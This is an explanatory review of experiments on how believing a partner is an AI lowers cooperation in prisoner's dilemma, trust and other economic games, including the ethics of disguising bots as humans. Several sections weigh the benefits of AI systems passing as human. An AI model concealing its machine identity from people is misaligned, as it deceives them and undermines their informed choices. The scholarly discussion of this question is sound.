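# Does believing a chatbot is human change how people cooperate with it? The experimental evidence

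## The games, the labels and how the effect is measured

The machine penalty is how much less people cooperate with a partner they believe is a machine than with one they believe is human. Researchers measure it with simple games played for real money, in which each participant chooses between earning more and helping their partner. Chatbots have made the subject more pressing because people often cannot tell from typed messages alone whether their partner is a person or a program.

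An experimenter can test the effect of this belief by having two sets of people play the same game with the same partner, a short program that follows a fixed rule, and telling one set that the partner is an AI and the other that it is a person. Since the program is the same, any difference in how they play must come from what they believe about it. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, ran this comparison in groups of three people and one program. They told 122 of their 236 participants that the fourth player was an AI and 114 that it was human, and used the same three simple programs under both labels.

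Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, stress that the penalty concerns partners whom people assume to be machines, correctly or not. They distinguish it from reluctance to rely on an algorithm's forecasts and reluctance to let machines make moral decisions. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), who studied large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind current chatbots) in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, also count a machine's technical shortcomings as part of the penalty. The narrower sense is more useful because people can fail to cooperate with a clumsy program without being prejudiced against machines.

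### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of the evidence on cooperation comes from the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, used the following points, each worth eight pence, in a laboratory experiment with the language model GPT-5.2:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
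| **Player cooperates** | 30 each | player 0, partner 37 |
| **Player defects** | player 37, partner 0 | 17 each |

If the partner cooperates, a player earns 37 points by defecting and 30 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player earns 17 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting earns more in both cases, so someone who cares only about points and will never meet the partner again should defect. But if both players defect, they get 17 each, when they could have had 30 each by cooperating. Anyone who cooperates in a one-shot game gives up either 7 or 17 points, so researchers read cooperation as a sign that the player cares about the partner or about acting decently.

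Repetition changes the sums. Suppose that after every round the game goes on with probability δ, and that both players follow a rule that economists call grim trigger: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever. A player who breaks the peace gains 7 points once (37 − 30) and loses 13 points (30 − 17) in every later round. On average δ/(1 − δ) later rounds follow. Cooperation is worth keeping up if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

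13 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 7, which rearranges to δ ≥ (37 − 30)/(37 − 17) = 0.35.

Anwar and Georgalos set the continuation probability δ at 0.8, well above the threshold. On average, four more rounds then follow, so steady cooperation brings an expected 150 points and immediate defection brings 105. Milder rules than permanent punishment depend only on the previous round and sometimes forgive defection. These rules need a δ of at least 17/30, or about 0.57, which 0.8 also exceeds.

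Even so, cooperation is not guaranteed. The best reply to a partner who always defects is to defect, so mutual defection is stable too, and the outcome depends on what each player expects of the other. As Anwar and Georgalos point out, this calculation is the same for a human and an AI partner. A label can therefore affect cooperation only by changing what the player expects the partner to do or how much the player dislikes earning at the partner's expense.

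### Games of sharing, trust and common funds

In the dictator game, the simplest of the others, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split. Because the recipient cannot retaliate, the first player has no strategic reason to give, so the amount given measures willingness to share.

In the ultimatum game, the recipient can accept the proposed split or refuse it, which leaves both players with nothing. Offers are harder to interpret than gifts in the dictator game because they reflect both generosity and fear of a refusal. Refusals measure how much money a person will give up rather than accept a split they find unfair.

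In the trust game, one player hands money, or in some versions control over a decision, to a second player, who can reward that trust or keep the gains. In a common version, the experimenter triples whatever the first player sends. Researchers use the amount sent to measure trust and the amount returned to measure trustworthiness.

Public goods games extend the prisoner's dilemma to groups. Each player receives an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and splits equally among all players. A player's earnings in a round are E − c + γC/N, where E is the endowment, c the player's own contribution, C the group's total contribution, γ the multiplier and N the number of players. Mutzner and colleagues gave each of four players 100 tokens and multiplied the pot by 1.5, so a player got back only 0.375 tokens for each token they contributed.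 If all four contribute everything, each ends the round with 150 tokens, against 100 if nobody contributes. But if one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, that player ends with 212.5 tokens and the others with 112.5 each.

Contributions measure cooperation with a group. Players often see only the total, which makes it hard to single out a machine in the group. Experimenters also have to keep people from acting selfishly in a round they know is the last, so Makovi and colleagues told participants that the game could last 40 rounds and stopped it after 20.

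### What participants know about the partner

With a true label, the experimenter correctly states what the partner is. When the partner is an AI, this is disclosure. Anwar and Georgalos disclosed the AI by stating in their instructions that participants would face a chatbot running on a large language model. With a false label, the experimenter calls a human an AI or an AI a human. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three and labelled each opponent on the screen as human or AI, although a human made every decision. Players saw the others' labels but never their own. Sundar and Nass (2000) used the technique before today's chatbots existed, in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*. They gave all participants an identical session with a computer, but told some that they were dealing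 with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers.

Experimenters can also withhold the partner's identity, as Wang and colleagues did in a second version of their experiment. This avoids lying, but participants will then guess, partly from how the partner plays.

Outside the laboratory, nobody labels the partner as human or machine, so people judge from its manner. Google Duplex, a voice assistant that could book restaurant tables by telephone, said "um" and "ah". In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) describe this general strategy as passive concealment, in which the machine doesn't claim to be human but people wrongly conclude that it is. A chatbot can also explicitly claim to be a person. That claim has the same content as a false label, but people have more reason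 to doubt it because it comes from the other player rather than the experimenter.

A partner can talk like a human without people believing it is one. In the main version of Wang and colleagues' experiment, people exchanged messages with fluent AI partners before every choice and knew throughout that these partners were machines.

### Separating identity from behaviour

Comparing how often people cooperate with a human and with a bot, all under true labels, is useful but cannot isolate the machine penalty, because the partners also behave differently. In every version of Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, GPT-5.2 opened by cooperating in about 90% of games or more. Someone who cooperates readily with such a partner may be responding to how it plays and ignoring what it is. Conversely, Makovi and colleagues note that a program's odd moves in a repeated game can ruin cooperation even with people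 who have nothing against machines.

Researchers can separate the effect of belief from the effect of behaviour by varying the partner and the label independently. This gives four conditions: a person labelled human, a person labelled AI, a program labelled human and a program labelled AI. Comparing the two labels on the same kind of partner measures the effect of belief. Comparing a person with a program under the same label measures the effect of behaviour. In their review of the field, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) illustrate this crossed design with the prisoner's dilemma experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019).

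A researcher who only wants to measure the penalty needs just half of the design. Makovi and colleagues used only human players and changed what they believed about one another, while Mutzner and colleagues kept the programs fixed and changed their label. Over many rounds, though, a person who gives less to a supposed machine may provoke the human behind the label into giving less in return, which can lead the first person to give even less. Only the first round is free of these reactions, so later rounds measure the label's total effect, including how the partner responds.

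False labels also have the drawback of deceiving participants. Psychologists and sociologists accept deception if they explain it to participants afterwards, but economics has norms against it. Makovi and colleagues defend it by arguing that no honest design can pair people with partners who behave exactly like humans but whom they believe to be machines. They concede that regular participants on online platforms have encountered deception before, and that some may assume a supposed human is a bot.

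### Why a label might or might not matter

From the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University argued that people treat computers as social partners out of habit, which implies that labels should make little difference. This thesis is known as Computers Are Social Actors. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) had 56 students rank twelve items by their usefulness for surviving in a desert, then discuss the ranking with a computer. The software used a fixed formula to derive its ranking from each student's, so that the two always differed by the same amount. Students who were told they would receive the same evaluation as the computer saw it as more similar to themselves, thought its information was better and moved their final rankings closer to its suggestions than students who expected to be evaluated on their own work alone. Telling students that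 they and the computer were "the blue team" had no effect.

Nass and colleagues concluded that people act as if computers deserved human treatment, even though they know computers do not. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) described this as a mindless application of social rules. Reeves and Nass made the boldest claim in *The Media Equation*, where they argued that the human brain has not evolved fast enough to tell media apart from real people and places. On that view, people should treat a chatbot that talks and plays like a person roughly as they would treat a person, whatever the instructions call it.

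The 1996 experiment shows that people respond socially to a computer, but not whether they respond as strongly as they would to a person, because the students had no human teammate to compare with. A later replication also weakened the claim that the habit is permanent. In 1994 Nass's group had reported that people rate a computer tutor more kindly when they fill in the questionnaire on that same computer than on another one next door, as if out of politeness. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people; the original had about ten in each condition. The original study found average ratings of 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, while Heyselaar found 5.7 on both. She suggests that people were polite in the 1990s because a computer with social manners was a novelty. Her participants may also have assumed that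 the two machines shared data over a network, and been polite to both. Either way, a null result for desktop computers does not settle how people treat a chatbot that converses.

The rival prediction comes from the Threshold Model of Social Influence, developed in virtual reality research. According to the meta-analysis *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025), the model predicts that when two partners behave equally realistically, people give stronger deliberate social responses to the one they believe is human, while their quick, automatic reactions are the same to both. People see the supposed machine as lacking a full mind. Psychologists usually divide the perception of mind into agency, the ability to act and take responsibility, and experience, the ability to feel.

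The Threshold Model and Computers Are Social Actors disagree more about money than about small courtesies. A person might thank a chatbot by reflex and still see no reason to share ten pounds with it. Most of the games involve deliberate choices with money at stake, so the Threshold Model predicts a machine penalty in them, while the strong version of Computers Are Social Actors predicts little or none.

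### Effect sizes, doubters and null results

Experiments report the penalty in tokens, pence or percentage points, which can't be compared directly across games. Cohen's d puts them on one scale by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, the typical spread between individuals. In the bargaining game of Godazgar and colleagues, in groups that mixed the two labels, players labelled human earned an average of 87.9 pence a round and players labelled AI earned 72.5. Dividing the difference of 15.4 pence by a standard deviation of roughly 35 pence gives a d of 0.44. If earnings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen player labelled human would out-earn a randomly chosen player labelled AI about 62 times in 100. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Hedges' g, common in meta-analyses, is d corrected for small samples. The correction lowers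 d by about 4% in a study of 20 people and by almost nothing in a study of several hundred.

The suspicion check is needed because a label can affect only people who believe it. Mutzner and colleagues asked at the end whether participants had ever doubted the description of their group, and 44 of the 236 (18.6%) said yes. Excluding them did not substantively change the results. If the doubters had ignored the label, a true gap of 10 tokens would have shown up as about 8. The check is imperfect, since the question can itself plant a doubt, and in this experiment the doubters who had been told "human" were right. Asking people to recall the label, as Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues did, is a weaker check because participants can remember a label without believing it.

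An experiment may detect no penalty because there is none or because the experiment is too small to find it. An equivalence test helps distinguish these cases. Researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter and test whether the data rule out effects at least that large in either direction. In practice, the 90% confidence interval must fall entirely within the chosen bounds. Mutzner and colleagues set their bounds at 5 tokens either way, 5% of the endowment, and the label's effect on contributions fell within them. They did not preregister these bounds, which leaves some room for choosing ones that suit the result.

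Godazgar and colleagues tested whether the earnings gap changed when they described the AI as a delegate, deciding on behalf of a particular person, instead of as an independent agent. They found no difference between the two descriptions, but they could not quite rule out one as large as their bounds of 7.1 pence either way. Their interval ran from −7.2 to 5.7 pence, just past the lower bound, and the p-value was 0.051 against the usual cut-off of 0.05.

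## What people do when told the truth, a lie or nothing about their partner

Much of the debate about whether machines should identify themselves goes back to a prisoner's dilemma experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues. They recruited 698 people in the United States and Canada on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, in December 2017 and January 2018. Each person played at least 50 rounds with one partner, which was either another participant or S++, a program that learns as it plays. The experimenters told 170 of the 350 people with a human partner the truth, and told the other 180 that their partner was a bot. They told 188 of the 348 people who played with S++ the truth, and told the other 160 that their partner was human.

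### Fifty rounds with a true or false label

Participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with S++ and in 41% with another person, mainly because cooperation between people declined over the 50 rounds while cooperation with S++ held steady. But people cooperated about ten percentage points less with a partner they believed was a bot. If that belief lowered cooperation by ten points for both kinds of partner, the averages imply cooperation rates of roughly 51% with a bot labelled as human, 46% with a person labelled as human, 41% with a bot labelled as a bot and 36% with a person labelled as a bot. S++ therefore drew more cooperation than a correctly labelled person only when people believed it was human. By the end of the game, people cooperated with the openly labelled bot as much as correctly labelled human pairs cooperated with each other, but only because cooperation in those pairs had declined.

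Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues detected no effect of the label in round 1, before anyone had seen their partner move. They did detect one in rounds 2 and 3, even after adjusting for how often the partner had cooperated so far. Their regression coefficients for the human label are 0.13 in round 1, 0.47 in round 2 and 0.40 in round 3, each with a standard error of about 0.15. If these are log-odds, as is usual for such a model, the human label raised the odds of cooperating by about 14%, 60% and 50% in the three rounds.

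The round 1 estimate is too imprecise to show that the label had no effect, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a 15% fall in the odds to a 53% rise. People may have started out even-handed and then judged the same moves more harshly when they came from a supposed bot. Or they may have been biased from the start, and the experiment was too small to detect it. The difference matters because the researchers describe the effect as a prior prejudice, which ought to affect people's first move.

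The researchers found no sign that the gap narrowed over the 50 rounds, although people who played with S++ had plenty of time to see how it behaved. They had hoped participants would come to recognise a good partner. "Sadly, we failed at this goal," Talal Rahwan, one of the senior researchers, said in Scientific American's *People Don't Learn to Trust Bots*.

Before the game, they also told another 190 people, who knew they were playing a bot, that the data suggested people do better if they treat the bot like a human. This group cooperated at essentially the same rate as people who received no advice. However, one sentence of advice is a weak treatment, and this one was rather vague. Participants defected against human partners in more than half of all rounds, so treating a bot like a human need not mean cooperating with it.

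The evidence behind the advice was not conclusive either. People who cooperated more earned more, with correlations of 0.52 when the partner was human and 0.58 when it was a bot. But a cooperative partner both raises a player's earnings and makes the player more willing to cooperate, so these correlations overstate how much a player could gain by cooperating more.

### How S++ rewards, punishes and lowers its expectations

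In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) compared S++ with 24 other algorithms for repeated games and found that only S++ came near the top on all six of their measures. They illustrate S++ with a prisoner's dilemma that gives each player 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing.

Before the game begins, S++ computes a range of deals the two players could settle on. Both could cooperate in every round, for 3 points each. One could always exploit the other, for 5 points and 0. They could also alternate between two outcomes, for instance by taking turns to exploit each other, which averages 2.5 points each. For each of five such deals, the version that played with people has one strategy that simply keeps to the deal and another that enforces it with punishment. Three other strategies,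 including one that learns the best reply to the partner's habits, bring the total to thirteen.

A program using a punishing strategy keeps its side of a deal as long as its partner does. If the partner breaks the deal, the program plays to hold down the partner's earnings until the partner is worse off than if they had kept it, then returns to the original offer. Suppose the deal is mutual cooperation and the partner defects once, earning 5 points instead of 3. The program defects in the next round. If the partner defects again, they earn 1 point, for a total of 6, the same as they would have earned from two rounds of cooperation. After another round of mutual defection, the partner has 7 points instead of the 9 they would have earned by cooperating throughout, so the program returns to cooperating after two rounds of punishment. If the partner cooperates during the first round of punishment,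 they earn nothing and have 5 points instead of 6, so the program returns to cooperating after one.

S++ chooses among its strategies by means of an aspiration level, a number that stands for the payoff per round it treats as satisfactory. It considers only strategies that could pay at least that much, follows one of them for a few rounds and then updates the level:

new level = λᵐ × old level + (1 − λᵐ) × R,

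where m is the number of rounds it has just played, R is its average payoff in them, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly it learns. In Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment the level started at 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. If λᵐ is 0.9 and the partner's defections hold the program to 1 point a round, the level drops to 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. After enough bad rounds, strategies that promise less than mutual cooperation also qualify, and the program becomes less likely to try for it.

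S++'s aspiration level fell over the 50 rounds whenever it played with people, and fell further when they knew they were playing with a bot. In simulated games between two copies of S++, the level stayed much higher. Some of the ten-point gap may therefore come from the program's own reaction, and the gap might have been smaller with a program that kept aiming for mutual cooperation.

### The same algorithm, disguised, in another game

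Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020), in *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, found a game in which, unlike in the S++ experiment, disguising a program as human did not help it gain cooperation. In their Block Dilemma, two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three. A valid set, such as three blocks of one colour or three of one shape, pays the sum of the numbers on the blocks in cents. An invalid set costs the player a quarter of that sum. The squares are worth most, so two players do best over several rounds by taking turns to have the squares, but each must trust the other to return the favour. They can also settle for sets that pay both reasonably well every round, which is safer but less profitable.

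Ten pairs of people who could not communicate mostly settled for the safe arrangement, and none took turns with the squares. Pairs of programs often took turns and almost never chose the safe arrangement. When people played against a robot that gave no signals, the two sides cooperated in only about a quarter of rounds. The robot ran a descendant of S++ that, when it cannot exchange messages with its partner, chooses its moves exactly as S++ does.

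This could mean that people were reacting to the robot as a robot or to the way it played. Whiting and colleagues therefore seated ten new participants opposite a person who secretly took every move from the algorithm. Like the human pairs, these participants believed they were playing against a human making ordinary choices, but the results still resembled those with the robot. Compared with ordinary human pairs, there were significantly more rounds of open conflict (p = 0.014), overall cooperation was lower with borderline significance (p = 0.087), and participants earned only about half as much.

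With so few participants, the size of the effect is uncertain. The comparison with human pairs does isolate the effect of the partner's strategy, because nothing else differed. The comparison with the robot is harder to interpret, because participants could talk to the robot but not to the disguised player, and a robot arm differs from a person in more than its label. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate machine penalty. It does establish that the algorithm's strategy was enough to severely reduce cooperation, even when the algorithm wasn't labelled a machine.

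The reason is the algorithm's aspiration level, which starts too high for the safe arrangement's payoff to meet. After the opening rounds, the algorithm therefore tries either to take turns with the squares or to keep them all, while its human partner looks for something safer. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the obvious fair outcome and also meets S++'s aspiration level, so both players aim for it. Hiding that a partner is a machine can remove a bias against machines, but people will still clash with a partner whose play they can't understand.

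### Whether people can agree to be deceived

Even if disguise does raise cooperation, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that only the people who deal with the machines can choose to allow it, because making that choice for them would violate their autonomy and dignity. They suggest that people might agree to be misled if they know that openness makes their dealings with machines worse and care enough about the loss.

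People cannot agree to this deception case by case, because a machine that asks for permission to pass as human reveals that it is a machine. The researchers conclude that people would have to agree to a general policy that lets machines deceive them in certain circumstances without asking at the time. They leave open whether such a policy could be ethically justified or socially acceptable.

The argument is right that the machine can't ask, but its conclusion is stronger than it needs to be, because someone else can ask earlier. A bank could ask new customers whether they mind not knowing if a person or a program answers their messages, much as patients in a drug trial agree not to know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. Each customer could then refuse, which they couldn't do under a policy adopted by majority. This wouldn't work for people who never signed up for anything, such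 as the restaurant staff who took calls from Google Duplex. For them, the only options are disclosure or a rule that others have made on their behalf.

Virginia Dignum, an AI ethics researcher who took no part in the experiment, told Scientific American that people should be able to find out afterwards whether they had dealt with a bot. Letting people find out afterwards preserves the benefit of disguise in a single call, but it helps less in a long relationship, because someone who learns the truth after one conversation will know it in the next. Dignum added that when she calls customer service with a simple question, she just wants the answer. In such a case, both the deception and the benefit from it are small.

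The prisoner's dilemma also makes hiding a bot's identity look more beneficial than it often would be. Both players gain if both cooperate, so a participant who mistakes a bot for a human can profit from the mistake. A company's bot may serve other aims and could then exploit the extra cooperation, as Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues acknowledge. Their example of a benign use is the help desk, where callers who distrust the bot may wait for a human and get help later. *Human-Machine Interactions*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press statement on the experiment, leaves it to society to negotiate which encounters require openness and which can put efficiency first.

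The case for a policy of disguise also assumes that the drop in cooperation caused by disclosure lasts. With S++, it persisted over 50 rounds. But Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, found that when people chose their partners, disclosure at first made them choose bots less and later helped the bots outcompete humans.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues cite orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen as an example of people sometimes choosing not to know whom they are dealing with. They state that the practice reduced discrimination against women, but the evidence is less certain. In *Orchestrating Impartiality*, Goldin and Rouse (2000) compared how the same musicians fared with and without a screen, and concluded that the screen made women more likely to advance and be hired. They also acknowledged that some of their estimates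 had large standard errors and that one effect persistently ran the other way. In *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*, Pallesen points out that their hiring results showed an advantage for women of about 5 percentage points in completely blind auditions and about 1 point over all rounds, and that neither figure was statistically significant.

According to The Japan Times' *blind auditions help women succeed* (2019), another critic could not work out how Goldin and Rouse got their much-quoted figure of 50%. Goldin replied that it came from people who had auditioned under both procedures and applied only to certain stages. Fang and O'Flaherty (2020), in *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality*, extended the analysis and found that blind auditions also led orchestras to hire more Asian musicians. The screen may well have worked, but we can't tell from the data how large its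 effect was.

Even if the analogy with blind hiring otherwise held, it would have a weakness that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues themselves point out. Blind hiring is both fair and efficient, but nobody owes fairness to a bot, and hiding what it is may be efficient but disrespectful to the person dealing with it. Two other differences matter more for the experiment. An orchestra uses a screen at auditions to restrain its own judgement, while a disguised bot usually serves whoever deployed it. The jury also knows about the screen and isn't told that a woman behind it is a man, whereas some participants in the experiment were told that a bot was human.

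The screen therefore resembles withholding the partner's identity, not giving a false label. A publicly known policy of disguise would have much the same effect, because people who know that some machines may pass as human have reason to doubt any partner who seems human. They could no longer be as confident as the participants the experimenters lied to. Whether disguise would still increase cooperation depends on how people treat a partner who might be either human or machine, and the 2019 experiment had no group in that position.

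### When people cannot tell who is deciding

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) did include such a group. Its preregistered online experiment involved 3,552 people, of whom about 2,900 played games and about 650 only judged decisions afterwards. In every pairing, ChatGPT could make one player's decision. That player still received the resulting money, so anyone who treated ChatGPT badly also left a person with less money.

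In one version, ChatGPT had a 50% chance of taking over. In another, the supported player chose whether to delegate. In both, the partner gave two answers to each situation, one in case the human was deciding and one in case ChatGPT was. In the third version, the supported player could delegate secretly, and the partner gave a single answer without knowing who was deciding. The players learned nothing about anyone's choices until the end.

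Two of the five games have not been described yet. In the stag hunt, players earn 8 units each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator earns 1 and the defector 5. Defecting against a cooperator therefore earns less than cooperating, so the only selfish reason to defect is doubt that the partner will cooperate. In the coordination game, each player picks one of five planets, and both earn 5 units if they match and 2 if they do not. The table gives the results for the versions in which people knew who was deciding.

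| Decision | Human decides for the partner | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game: people who send money | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game: amount returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: people who cooperate | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt: people who cooperate | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game: people who pick the most popular planet, Earth | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum game: offer, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
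| Ultimatum game: lowest offer accepted, out of 10 | 4.12 | 4.17 |

Every difference is statistically significant, though the last is tiny. Dvorak and colleagues averaged all the decisions into an index in which higher values mean choices that tend to raise the players' earnings. When chance decided who played, the index was 0.69 towards humans and 0.65 towards ChatGPT. When the supported player had chosen to delegate, it was 0.71 towards humans and 0.63 towards ChatGPT. The standard deviation is about 0.18, so the gaps are roughly 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations, which is small to moderate.

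Nearly half of the players had used ChatGPT before, but their experience made no significant difference to the effect. It also did not help to tailor ChatGPT's decisions to its owner's answers to seven questions about personality, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency. Players doubted that these answers were enough to represent the other person.

Their caution was justified in only some of the games. ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, so anyone who defected in the stag hunt gave up 3 units. But it returned little money in the trust game and rarely chose Earth in the coordination game. The players got no feedback, so they could not learn which suspicions were right.

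The effect on earnings depends on whether ChatGPT's own choices are counted. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), a preprint of the study, calculates that if people treated each other the way they treated ChatGPT, average earnings would fall by 3.2% in the prisoner's dilemma, 3.5% in the trust game, 7.4% in the stag hunt, 8.7% in the coordination game and about 10% in the ultimatum game. The published version also counts ChatGPT's decisions, which were often generous. With these included, ChatGPT's involvement raised average earnings in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the ultimatum game, even though people behaved worse towards it than towards each other.

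When players did not know who was deciding, the drop disappeared. Their index was 0.71, against 0.69 for players who knew that a human was deciding. Dvorak and colleagues did not run an equivalence test, but their figures are consistent with a fall of about 0.01 at most, well below the 0.04 they found when players knew about ChatGPT's role. The pattern held for every decision in every game.

Players who could delegate used ChatGPT for 38% of their decisions when the partner would know and 41% when the partner would not. The difference is small but statistically significant, and the researchers suggest that people expected partners to react worse if they delegated openly. Delegation was popular either way, ranging from about a quarter of decisions in the stag hunt to more than half of the decisions on whether to send money in the trust game. Players may have delegated partly for convenience,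 since those who did so did not have to write a justification for their choice.

This kind of secrecy works only as long as people can't identify the machine from its behaviour. When the judges saw only a pair of decisions and tried to pick out ChatGPT's, they did no better than chance in four of the five games. In the fifth, the prisoner's dilemma, they were right 56% of the time because ChatGPT always cooperated. When they could also read a justification for each decision, they beat chance in every game except the coordination game. ChatGPT's justifications tended to be technical and refer often to expected payoffs, while people used plain language. But this was the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, and Dvorak and colleagues warned that later models might be harder to spot.

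### Why people treated an unknown partner as human

When asked afterwards to what extent they expected others to delegate to ChatGPT, the players gave an average answer of 2.86 on a scale from 0 to 4. They thought delegation was likely, but they still behaved as if a person were deciding.

Simple averaging does not explain this. If players treated an unknown partner as a blend of human and machine, weighted by how often people secretly delegated, the index would be about 0.67 (0.69 − 0.41 × 0.04). It was 0.71, about three standard errors higher, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

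In some of the games, people could treat an unknown partner like a human without any special kindness. Cooperating in the stag hunt pays if the partner cooperates at least half of the time. A player who thinks that 80% of humans would cooperate, but gives ChatGPT only a 45% chance of doing so, will cooperate with a human and defect against ChatGPT. If an unknown partner has a 41% chance of being ChatGPT, the player expects cooperation about 66% of the time and so cooperates, as with a human. A choice between two options can stay the same until doubt passes a threshold. In the trust game, however, people can adjust the amount they return by degrees, and Dvorak and colleagues found that they still treated the unknown partner like a human.

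*Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* suggests that people are lenient when they do not know whether their partner is a person or an AI. This describes the behaviour more than it explains it. One possible reason is that treating a person like a machine seems worse than making the opposite mistake. The money alone can't explain that difference in this experiment, since a human received it in either case. People would have to feel that they owe something to a person who is making the choice, such as returning the trust of someone who decided to trust them.

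A more mundane explanation is that people treat a partner as human by default and change their behaviour only when something draws their attention to the machine. The versions that identified the partner did this strongly, because players answered the same question twice, once for a human and once for ChatGPT, which encourages different answers. Players with an unknown partner answered only once. The double question may therefore have exaggerated how much worse players treated a partner they knew was a machine.

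The comparison is less likely to explain why people treated unknown partners well, because they treated them as well as they treated humans, and not at a level halfway between the two answers. The experiment had no group that knew it was facing ChatGPT and answered only once, which would have shown how much of the penalty came from the comparison.

The result is somewhat encouraging for a policy of disguise. People who knew that ChatGPT might be deciding gave an unknown partner the full benefit of the doubt, but these were single encounters, with no chance to be disappointed. Dvorak and colleagues caution that repeated play might change people's beliefs about how an AI behaves. Wang and colleagues came a little closer to repeated play, with ten rounds against changing partners. Their key results held when they withheld the partners' identity, but the partners in their game also talked.

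## Why an AI label lowers cooperation: expectations or willingness to exploit

An AI label can lower cooperation by making people expect less cooperation in return, or by making them more willing to exploit the partner. How to reduce the machine penalty depends on which explanation is right. A record of reliable cooperation by the AI would correct expectations that are too low, but people willing to exploit an AI would learn from it that they can do so safely.

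### Two routes to the same choice

Suppose a player thinks the partner will cooperate with probability p, and values each point the partner earns at a times a point of their own. A purely selfish player has an a of 0, and someone who cares equally about both players has an a of 1. With the payoffs in Anwar and Georgalos's prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is worth

p × (30 + 30a) + (1 − p) × 37a

and defecting is worth

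p × 37 + (1 − p) × (17 + 17a).

Subtracting one from the other and rearranging, the player should cooperate if

p > (17 − 20a) / (10(1 + a)).

A player with a p of 0.6 and an a of 0.5 cooperates because p is above the threshold of 7/15, or about 0.47. Now suppose the partner is labeled an AI. If the label lowers a to 0.4, the threshold rises to 0.64 and the player defects, despite expecting as much cooperation as before. The player also defects if the label instead lowers p to 0.4 and leaves a unchanged. An experimenter who records only the choice sees the same defection in both cases.

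Expectations affect the decision only for players with a moderate level of concern for their partner. A player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 7 points, and the partner gains 30. A player with an a below 7/30 (0.23) therefore defects even when certain that the partner will cooperate, so a partner's reputation for reliability makes no difference. A player who cooperates with a defector gives up 17 points, and the partner gains 20, so a player with an a above 0.85 cooperates regardless of what they expect.

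Researchers can separate expectations (p) from concern for the partner (a) by asking people what they expect the partner to do. They can also let people choose after the partner has cooperated, so that p is 1 and only a can differ. Or they can use a game in which concern for the partner matters less. In the stag hunt that Dvorak and colleagues used, for example, lowering a from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the threshold only from 0.28 to 0.31.

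### Exploiting an AI that has already cooperated

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) used all of these methods in nine online experiments with 1,975 people in the United States. Each person played one game once and knew whether the partner was a human or an AI. The AI cooperated at the same rate as people had in the same role.

In their trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points for each player or hand the decision to the second. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first player. Sharing is worth more to the second player if 70 + 70a > 100, or a > 0.43. The probability p does not affect this choice because the first player has already cooperated.

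In three other games, the players chose simultaneously. In the prisoner's dilemma, they earned 70 points each for mutual cooperation and 30 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector earned 100 and a lone cooperator earned nothing. In the game of chicken, mutual defection earned nothing, while a lone cooperator still earned 20 points. In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation earned each player 100 points, defecting always earned 50, and a lone cooperator earned nothing.

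| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

The second players in the trust game provide the best evidence of exploitation. They knew that their partner had trusted them, so low expectations of AI cannot explain why the share who reciprocated was 41 percentage points lower with an AI partner than with a human. The first players, who had nothing to gain by defecting against a partner they trusted, treated humans and AIs alike.

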